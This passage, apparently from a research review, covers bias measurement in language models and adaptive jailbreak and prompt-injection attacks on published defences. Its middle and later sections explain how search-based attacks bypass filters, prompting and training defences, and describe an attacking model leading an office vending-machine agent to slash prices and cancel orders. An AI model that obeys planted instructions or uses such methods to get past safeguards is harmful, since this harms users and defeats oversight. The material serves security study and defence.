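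Gonen and Goldberg argue that real discrimination is more likely to come from these leftover associations than from analogies, which they call "party tricks". A program trained on past hiring decisions could learn to favour words that men tend to use in their résumés, even without data on applicants' gender. They did not build such a program, so their experiments show that this discrimination is possible but not how often it would occur.

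### Faults in the benchmarks

A new measure that can overturn a claim also needs to be checked. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) audited four benchmarks used to measure stereotyping. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs pair a stereotyped sentence with a contrasting one and record which a language model rates as more probable. WinoBias and Winogender test whether a program correctly identifies whom "he" or "she" refers to, and compare its accuracy when the person's job fits the gender stereotype and when it doesn't.

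Four of the researchers examined all 120 test items from Winogender and a sample of 100 from each of the other datasets. They looked for faults in what each item was meant to measure and in how it measured it. The last column of the table also includes items whose only faults were basic, such as spelling mistakes or inconsistent wording.

| Benchmark | Items with no fault | Items with no fault or only basic ones |
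|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choice of next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, solvable from grammar | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needs world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

Proofreading would therefore have fixed very few items. The item in the paper's title comes from StereoSet, which labels it a test of racial stereotypes. It begins with "I really like Norweigan salmon" (misspelled in the original) and tests whether a model rates an exchange student as more likely to star in art shows or on the football team. A CrowS-Pairs item compares "Vince was poor so he had very little money" with the same sentence about a rich Vince. The first sentence is more probable because of what "poor" means, but the benchmark counts a model's preference for it as a stereotype.

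In a separate count, an experienced annotator judged 28% to 35% of the sampled items in StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias to be unnatural English. He also found that 39% of StereoSet's within-sentence items compared things that were not comparable, such as a nationality with an occupation. In 33% of the CrowS-Pairs items, the two sentences were not more and less stereotyped versions of the same thing. A few people made these judgments on small samples, and others might judge differently. But so few of the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs items were free of faults that moderate disagreement would not change the conclusion.

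The scoring of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs is also flawed. Both treat a model as unbiased if it picks the stereotyped sentence half the time, but a model that chose at random would get the same score. A developer could therefore move a model closer to 50% without making it fairer. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared several such measures with the bias that five language models showed in a practical task. CrowS-Pairs tracked that bias less closely than some of the others, which the paper attributes partly to the problems that Blodgett and colleagues had found.

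### Chatbots that pass the direct tests

Large language models brought a new way of reducing bias, through human-feedback training. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like those rated highly. Raters tend to mark down openly racist answers, so the model learns to avoid them. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether this training also affected prejudice expressed without mentioning race.

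The researchers adapted the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge the same message in two dialects. One tweet in African American English began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard English version began "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model gave adjectives like "intelligent" and "lazy". They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 2,019 matched pairs and a set of unmatched tweets.

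When researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans by name, the adjectives the models most strongly associated with them were all positive. When dialect was the only cue, the strongest associations were all negative. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the pattern.

To isolate the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without it, with GPT-3.5. On a scale from -2 to 2, the average favourability of the openly expressed stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The covert ones went from -1.15 to -1.03, a change that was not statistically significant. The gap between open and covert stereotypes therefore widened, as Hofmann and colleagues emphasise, but because the open ones improved. They also state that models trained with human feedback show stronger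 covert prejudice, but this comparison doesn't establish that, since the increase in strength was not statistically significant either. With only one pair of models, other differences between the two versions could also have affected the results.

The prejudice also affected hypothetical decisions. In trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the tasks, and no court decides cases this way. The results are therefore better evidence that dialect can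 change a model's decision than of how much it would change decisions in real cases.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar gap without using dialect. GPT-4 did very well on existing bias tests. For instance, it correctly answered that there was not enough information in 98% of questions designed to tempt a model into relying on a stereotype. The researchers then gave it a task modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair social groups with good or bad words. Their version gives a model a shuffled list of words and tells it to write one of two names or groups beside each. The bias score is

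(share of the first group's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of the second group's words that fit its stereotype) - 1.

The bias score runs from -1 to 1, and zero means no bias. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned seven words to "girl", five of them from the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them from the sciences. That answer scores 5/7 + 5/7 - 1, or about 0.43. In another, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black", which scores the maximum of 1. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes, and larger models tended to score higher.

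*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, including Bai and Hofmann, 2025) suggests a cause, arguing that human-values training can make a model less likely to represent race internally, so the model fails to recognise a stereotype when it appears indirectly.

### Tests of newer models

The association result has held up on several later models, but it was much weaker in some that reasoned step by step. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, reran the test on 15 of the stereotypes. Without step-by-step reasoning, all four model families were biased, with average scores between 0.413 and 0.589. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 0.589 to 0.181. OpenAI's score fell from 0.413 to 0.130, though this compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 barely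 changed.

Reasoning lowered the bias score most for the association between race and guilt, which people widely recognise as a harmful stereotype, and hardly at all for skin tone or body weight. Apsel and Jones point out that words like "dark" and "thin" have many meanings unrelated to people. They also found no comparable drop for associations that did not involve social groups. Reasoning may make a model more likely to detect that a question involves a sensitive stereotype. If so, the lower score might again reflect a model avoiding bias it can detect. The experiment did not test whether the model's decisions became fairer.

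Other studies apply the association test to new groups and settings. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found that models showed no bias when asked directly, but on the association test they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, which studies medical uses, reports an average score of 0.38 over 12,000 runs. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.45 and the very small Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22, in line with the earlier finding about model size.

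Models differ more in how they handle dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models a passage and a choice of two continuations. After a passage in African American English, Phi-4 chose the standard English continuation 59.9% of the time, but Gemma-3 chose the African American English one 63.4% of the time. The test measures which dialect a model chooses, so a model could match a speaker's dialect every time and still associate that dialect with low-status jobs.

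### How a changed measure differs from an attack

Changing the measure resembles an adaptive attack, since both are ways to look for failures where the developer did not optimise. Gonen and Goldberg studied the defence, saw what it left untouched and built their tests around that, as a good attacker would. In the 2024 preprint of the association study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues describe their test as designed to bypass explicit forms of alignment, which could also describe a jailbreak.

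But an attack requires someone trying to defeat the model's training, whereas people can run into the remaining bias in ordinary use, perhaps without noticing. For example, someone might write to a chatbot in African American English, or an employer might ask it to compare two applicants. Measures that work against attackers, such as suspending accounts or limiting the number of tries, would not help these users.

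A successful attack is also easier to interpret than a bad score on a new bias test. Any method within the threat model counts if it gets the forbidden result, although it can be hard to decide whether a result is the forbidden one, as a later section discusses. A bad bias score might come from a flaw in the test. Researchers can invent any number of tests, and some will find bias in almost any model because of how they word their questions. A new test counts against a claim only if it is valid and concerns the harm that the claim was about.

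The case against the embedding method is strong by that standard. Bolukbasi and colleagues made a claim about applications, which use the relations among all the words. If they had claimed only to remove the gender direction from neutral words, their result would still hold.

### Whether associations predict decisions

The main objection to the association tests is that a model may have learned a stereotype without acting on it. Psychologists have had the same argument about people for decades, and the evidence on whether Implicit Association Test scores predict behaviour is mixed. Bai and colleagues accept that the predictive value is disputed, and they don't want a model with no associations, because it might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

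Early work on embeddings supported the objection. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared a standard association score with errors in practical tasks and found a positive relationship only in very restricted settings. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that the choice of test data could determine whether a relationship appeared. A strong relationship vanished (r² = 0.025) when the paper measured a model's internal bias on different data from that used in the practical task.

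Some of the early failures came from mismatched tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the 2020 comparison using the same words for both measures. The association score then predicted bias in working out whom pronouns refer to moderately to very well, but still predicted little or nothing about bias in hate-speech detection. Even an embedding with an association score of zero was noticeably less accurate for one gender's pronouns in stereotyped jobs.

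Bai and colleagues used two closely matched tests. After the word task, GPT-4 invented two people, such as Julia and Ben, and decided which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its word pairings may have influenced its decisions. Bai and colleagues also list as a limitation that the decisions closely mirrored the word lists.

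The strongest recent evidence on the other side comes from *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), which tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on Chilean surnames associated with the upper class. When the models had to divide 100 points among levels of social status, seven of the eight gave significantly more high-status points to the elite surnames than to common ones. For Gemini, the difference was 62 points. The models then scored otherwise identical applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. In five models, including Gemini, any effect of an elite surname was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names.

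This shows that a strong association can exist with almost no effect on decisions, but it is much weaker evidence that the two are unrelated in general. The correlation across models was 0.201, but with only eight models the 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.59 to 0.79, so the true relationship could be anything from fairly strongly negative to strongly positive. The study also covers only social class in one country, and its results may not carry over to race or dialect.

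The two studies also tested different kinds of decision. Abdullah X had the models score applicants one at a time from detailed evidence, while Bai and colleagues had them choose between two people with little to distinguish them. When Bai and colleagues instead asked yes-or-no questions about one person, GPT-4 was less biased. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for dialect. So both results may be right, and having a model rank job applicants against each other may carry a greater risk of bias than having it score each application separately.

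Dialect may also affect tasks that people don't usually think of as decisions about a person, such as labeling text. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) had 19 models label texts for researchers, using 35 pairs with the same content in standard and African American English, and found stereotypes in the labels. Such tests measure the effect in the task itself, so they avoid the dispute over associations. A company can check whether its hiring tool is fair in the same way, by changing only the name or dialect in an application and comparing the scores.

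## Jailbreak and prompt-injection defences under stronger attackers

Many defences for language models have failed when researchers tested them with stronger attackers, much as the embedding method failed when researchers measured bias differently. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero.

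### Four kinds of defence

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. In all their automated attacks, a program proposes an attempt, scores how close it came to succeeding, and uses the score to improve the next one. For most of the prompt-injection defences, they used 80 cases from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent handles email, travel bookings and team messages. They checked the successes by hand because programs that judge success make mistakes, as a later section discusses.

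Prompting defences add instructions to the text a model reads and leave the model unchanged. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols and tells the model to focus on it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the model focused on that request. Against these two defences, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. RPO, which adds automatically chosen wording to block jailbreaks, failed against 96% or 98% of attacks, depending on the method.

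Other developers train the model to resist known attacks. MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way against prompt injection, reportedly gave in to 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. They succeeded every time against StruQ, which also targets prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks.

Filter models work like the content filters described earlier but look for attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, 71% of attacks got past PIGuard and at least 90% got past each of the other three. Many successful attacks looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter that caught them would also block more harmless text.

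Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret word to repeat while it reads the incoming text. If the detector fails to repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it from its task. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same actions anyway, the instructions for them must have come from the material it read. Data Sentinel failed in every case. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, an attacker who knew exactly how the defence worked succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy helped a little, but an attacker with no knowledge of the defence still succeeded 76% of the time.

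The table gives the AgentDojo results for seven defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
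| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

On this model, Spotlighting barely reduced the success even of the fixed attack. The 1% figure came from combining it with MetaSecAlign, which was already trained against injections. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases when the model had no defence. A developer who tested only the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini could therefore have reported a perfect score for a useless defence.

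Adaptive search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 47% of cases with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard, rates that are also lower than the headline figures. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these rates but did not test this.

PIGuard resisted attacks better, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 74% without it. A filter that blocks much of what it screens will stop some attacks too. The 39% is an average, so it doesn't show whose tasks failed.

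Nasr and colleagues warn that their results do not rank the defences. They mostly followed each developer's own test procedure, so the 12 defences faced different tasks and attacks. The AgentDojo figures are easier to compare, but they come from a search whose results varied a good deal from run to run.

### People and automated attackers

They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote attacks by hand and watched the agent respond, without being told which defences were in place. The competition and the automated search shared 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defence. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario.

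This comparison favours the human participants, because many of them tried each scenario independently and the search had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search.

Most individual submissions failed. In the challenge that used MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any of the six models. The competition is therefore good evidence that a determined group will get past the defences, but not that a typical attempt will work.

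By 2026 automated attackers had overtaken people on some tests. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. In scenarios from a large public competition, it found more working attacks than the human competitors had. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from the same competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Once researchers reuse human-written attacks on newer models, the attacks become a static test, and a low success rate is no stronger evidence of security than it would be for any other fixed list of attacks.

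### A mistake from image classifiers

Machine-learning researchers had made this mistake before. After they discovered that tiny changes to an image could fool a classifier, they proposed many defences, and most failed when someone tested them properly. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks later broke more than 50 published defences.

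An influential paper in that effort was *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, from 2018. Standard attacks on image classifiers calculate which pixel changes will do the most damage. Some defences interfered with that calculation, for instance by adding randomness, but left the classifier as easy to fool as before. Attacks adjusted to allow for the interference broke most of these defences. Schwinn and colleagues describe such defences as security through obscurity, which Kerckhoffs warned against.

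Researchers then improved their tests by giving the attacker full access to the defended model, using standard strong attacks and comparing results on public leaderboards. They could also check the test itself by letting the attacker change an image without limit. This attack should always succeed, because the attacker can simply replace the image with another one, so a failure means something is wrong with the test.

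These habits were hard to carry over to language models. An attacker can adjust a pixel in tiny steps but can't do the same with a word, so the automated methods that worked on images became slow and unreliable on text. In early 2025, even attacks without limits often failed unless people put in considerable effort, so researchers could no longer rely on the old check. Companies kept their strongest models closed and changed them without notice, which made it hard for researchers to repeat one another's tests. Running a fixed list of known attacks took much less effort, but a developer could train a defence on the same kind of examples later used to test it.

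Schwinn and colleagues predicted in February 2025 that outside researchers would rarely test language-model defences adaptively, because few would have the money or the incentive. That prediction now looks too pessimistic. Nasr and colleagues published their attacks on 12 defences in October 2025. Many of these researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which fits the point about money, but smaller groups have since followed. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran adaptive attacks at ETH Zurich, a university, and their more effective method took about 36 minutes per run for a single task.

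### Is the strongest attacker a realistic one?

Some researchers accept that adaptive attacks break these defences but doubt that the results are a good measure of real danger. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, argue that red teaming should concentrate on what real attackers might do. They point out that a company can ban a suspicious account or patch its model, so a test that allows unlimited queries from an attacker who makes no effort to hide is unrealistic. An attacker with a copy of the model has little need for ingenious prompts, because brief retraining will usually remove the safeguards. They also want more tests of long conversations, since many studies look for a single message that works.

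*How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, made a similar complaint. According to its abstract, worst-case attackers are worth studying but take up a disproportionate share of the literature, and researchers have not carefully considered whether the jailbreaks they find matter for safety.

Several results support the critics. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program each filter's confidence score, which an outsider might not be able to see. Hofer and colleagues prepared attacks on a small open model, selected ones that worked, and tried them on larger models from other companies. The attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attackers who cannot practise on their target may therefore do much worse than laboratory figures suggest.

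Limiting the number of attempts also helps. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the formula from the first section would give

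1 - (1 - 0.047)^10 = 38% for ten attempts, and

1 - (1 - 0.047)^100 = 99% for a hundred.

The real attacker gained less from repeated attempts than the formula predicts, probably because some targets are much harder than others. Stopping the attacker after one attempt would have prevented most of the successes, but a limit of ten attempts would still have let the attacker succeed about a third of the time.

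Nasr and colleagues defend large attack budgets by saying they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. In their view, a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of rented processors does not offer real security. Their results also suggest that limiting queries would have saved few of the defences. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of 14 queries with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard.

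An attacker can also practise on a simulation before attacking the real system. Wallace and colleagues set GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Banning an account after a few suspicious messages would not stop an attacker who had already made most of their mistakes in a simulation.

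Hofer and colleagues' results for GPT-5 can support either side. When the attacker could query GPT-5 directly, the best attacks succeeded in about 5% of attempts. But one method, which searched for attacks that work across many tasks, succeeded at least once in 30% of the 80 combinations of user task and attacker goal. It never succeeded on travel tasks, which the researchers had left out of its preparation. A company with millions of users has to worry about the 30% figure, even if a single user might reasonably care about the 5%.

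Assumptions about realistic attackers also go out of date, because a defence that holds against this year's attackers may fail against anyone who can pay for next year's model. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had teams of AI agents search for prompt injections and varied the model that the agents ran on. With up to 150 queries per scenario, agents running on three versions of Gemini Flash never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon. Agents running on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded against it in 13% of scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73% of attacks by another copy of itself but only 34% of those by Gemini 4 Argon.

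Which attacker to use depends on the claim being tested. One reliable attack within the threat model is enough to refute a claim that a defence prevents prompt injection. But a company deciding whether to let an agent read its customers' email needs an estimate of how often attacks will succeed and how much harm they will do. Wang and colleagues list some of the questions involved, such as how many malicious users there are, what they want and how much computing power they have. Researchers cannot answer these questions with laboratory attacks, whatever the attack budget.

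Wang and colleagues' other main proposal, to give tests of a product's written safety rules priority over tests of "abstract social biases or ethical principles", is harder to accept. Written rules do make it clearer what counts as a failure. But the company usually writes them, and if they do not mention dialect, a filter that wrongly blocks African American English passes the test. Wang and colleagues themselves observe that a company may benefit from an addictive product that is unhealthy for vulnerable users, which is a good reason not to define harm by the company's rules. The ICML talk made similar complaints but reached nearly the opposite conclusion, calling for people from outside machine learning and security to take part in this research.

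### Simpler goals for attackers

Schwinn and colleagues think the main weakness is the goal set for the attacker. Whether a model's output is harmful is a matter of judgment, and people and programs often disagree about it. They propose goals that are easy to check, such as getting a model to use a slur or reveal a key it is supposed to protect. They also want researchers to test each type of harm separately and to use open models so that others can repeat the work.

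They acknowledge that simple tests can fail to reflect real threats. Image classifiers that withstood tiny changes to pixels still failed when the colours or the weather in a picture changed. Commercial systems also combine several safeguards, so testing one model in isolation may miss ways an attacker can get around them all.

The slur example is also a poor measure of hateful speech, as the moderation studies showed, though it is a good test of whether an attacker can make a model break a rule.

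Kurakin and colleagues apply the idea of simpler goals by requiring their attacker to make an agent take a harmless action unrelated to its task, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. A program can then check whether the agent took exactly that action. Harmless actions also separate an agent's ability to resist planted instructions from its ability to recognise danger, which earlier tests had mixed together. An agent might refuse to delete a user's files because it recognises the danger, yet obey a planted instruction that looked innocent. However, success with harmless actions may overstate how easily an attacker could cause serious harm. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker might combine several innocent-looking steps to cause harm, but they did not test such combinations.

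### Defences tested in 2026

Some researchers now include adaptive attacks when they propose or compare defences. *PIArena* (2026), a shared testing platform, compares eight defences using both fixed attacks and ones that change in response to the defence. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) proposes a defence for medical AI systems that reduced the share of harmful answers from 27–34% to 12–20%. Its developers then designed a separate attack against each of its three steps, assuming the attacker knew how the defence worked.

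*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) still followed the older practice, testing defences on small open models with a fixed set of 74 prompts, some from online forums and public code collections. These examples show that both practices continue, but not which is more common.

Later tests also found a gap between static and adaptive results, though a smaller one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested existing defences on the small model Qwen3-4B. The highest success rate averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were again among the best on the static tests, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them up to 50% of the time. These rates are lower than those of Nasr and colleagues, but the two studies used different models and attackers,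 so the defences have not necessarily improved.

The largest reported effort to make a model itself resistant to attacks is OpenAI's. Nasr and colleagues had noted that training image classifiers on a fixed collection of attacks failed, while generating new attacks throughout training gave some protection. OpenAI applied a version of this lesson by training GPT-Red, the attacking model, alongside a varied group of defending models, so that each side had to adapt as the other improved. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

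GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time in scenarios kept out of training. GPT-5.6 also withstood every attack in a human-written collection. It did less well on the hardest attacks and on unfamiliar types of task, with success rates from just over 50% to 89%. Some of those failures may be scoring errors. But OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train the model and to produce the under-4% figure, and an attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often. Wallace and colleagues themselves say robustness "remains far from solved".

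Kurakin and colleagues tested different models with a different attacker, and their results support the same conclusion. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which each model resisted their strongest attacker.

| Model under attack | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
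| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon is clearly harder to attack than its predecessors, but roughly doubling the number of queries raised the attacker's success rate from 13% to 34%. Google DeepMind switched off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models, so the figures apply to the models and not the products. In a smaller test with those protections on, a different attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, using no more than 25 queries.

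The defences that have held up best do not depend on the model's judgment. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence setups against an attacker that tried to extract planted secrets and adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. An ordinary program that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

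The attacker learned as it went along, so those 15,000 attempts were not independent random trials. If they had been, the true failure rate would very probably be below 0.02%, but a different attacker might still find a way through. The task also suited the defence, because a programmer can write a check for a secret that is known in advance. Dangerous advice is harder to check for, because no one can list every sentence that would count.

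For agents, the equivalent is to control what they can do. Progent does this by checking each action an agent tries to take against a set of permissions and blocking anything outside them, even if planted text has completely misled the agent. Narisetty and colleagues tested it on a small open model. A standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without the defence and 4.2% with it. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

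The adapted attack did worse than the standard one, which suggests that it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think the changes meant to get past Progent may have made the planted instructions less persuasive to the agent. They used only one adapted attack, and they work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools of this kind. They write in their abstract that developers had validated all such defences only on static tests, but they acknowledge in the paper that Progent's developers ran their own adaptive tests, in which attacks succeeded between about 0.5% and 4.2% of the time. The two sets of results agree, but neither involved an attacker as strong as the ones that broke the other defences.

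Nasr and colleagues left out a related group of defences, such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Most of their attacks could not have worked against these defences, because text that arrives after the plan cannot change it. This constraint is a much better reason for confidence than a low success rate on a list of attacks, but it also restricts what the agent can do. For example, if a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting it mentions to a calendar, the agent's next action has to depend on the untrusted email.

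Progent's restrictions also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task required about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Controls on actions don't protect users from harm caused by text alone. If planted text leads an agent to give its user a misleading summary, the defence has no forbidden action to block.

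## Whether attack success rates measure safety

The previous section compared defences mostly by attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, argue that researchers often draw unsupported conclusions from such comparisons. Their 2024 workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, argued that people generally should not compare these rates across time, settings or systems. Their later paper is less absolute and gives two conditions for a sound comparison.

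### Two conditions for a sound comparison

Their analogy is a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. To conclude that the new treatment is better, researchers must generalise from the patients in the trial to other patients and accept three-year survival as a good enough measure, regardless of side effects and cost. They must also measure survival over the same period for both treatments. The same conditions apply to concluding that a new jailbreak that scores 65% is better than an old one that scores 40%.

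The first condition, conceptual coherence, requires the two quantities to be of the same kind, so that comparing them makes sense. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to accurately measure the quantity it is meant to estimate. A larger test satisfies neither condition, because more data reduces random error but not systematic error.

Chouldechova and colleagues define the attack success rate by adding probabilities to security's threat model. Their version specifies which responses count as undesirable (the success criterion), which harmful requests the attacker makes and how often (the distribution of goals), and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and how many tries are allowed. The true rate, a, is the probability that an attack made under those conditions achieves a goal drawn from that distribution. In practice, a tester uses a list of prompts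 in place of the distribution and a judge in place of the criterion, and either can be a poor substitute.

### One response against 392

In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts against the model Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for a leading rival method. Their jailbreak varied the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. They collected eight responses to each prompt under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a program picked the most promising one for the judge to score. For the rival method, they scored a single response per prompt.

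With 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. The 89% figure estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% figure estimates how often a single response does, so comparing them can't show whether the rival method is just as good. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the rival method 392 tries as well, which would have been possible because it had produced 500 candidate attacks for each prompt.

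They also repeated the experiment with 49 responses per prompt at every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose much more as the settings became more random.

Two sets of prompts can have the same average success rate for a single response but very different success rates over repeated tries. Suppose 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and the other 80 never do. A single response succeeds 20% of the time on average, and 49 tries per prompt still succeed on only 20% of the prompts. If every prompt instead succeeds 20% of the time, the average for a single response is the same, but 49 tries per prompt will almost certainly succeed at least once on every prompt.

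Unequal numbers of tries can also make a jailbreak seem more effective than it is. Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods in 2024, allowing each about 50 tries per prompt but giving the unaltered prompts only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered prompt to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, 83% of the prompts produced at least one successful response. The best jailbreak in Chu's study scored 88%, with a margin of 4 points, and many others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their results are not strictly comparable, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most responses.

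The 83% may also be too high. It comes from very random sampling, which can produce garbled text, and the judge had 50 chances per prompt to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flagged 3% of harmless responses, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one of a prompt's 50 responses with probability 1 - 0.97^50, or about 78%, even if the model never complied. Simple repetition is still the right baseline for a jailbreak that gets 50 tries, but someone needs to check the successes counted for both methods.

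Researchers also calculate rates with the same name in different ways. Some score an attack on the prompts they used to develop it, while others use new prompts. Some allow a different attack for each prompt, while others require one attack to work on all of them. In one paper, "Top-1" means the share of prompts on which at least one of several attacks works, and in another it means the success rate of the single best attack.

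The number of tries matters for AI agents too. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested whether an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be made to carry out five planted tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The average also combined tasks of very different severity, from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The theft succeeded less often than most of the other tasks but would do far more damage, so CAISI recommends reporting each task separately.

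### "Harmful" prompts that break no rule

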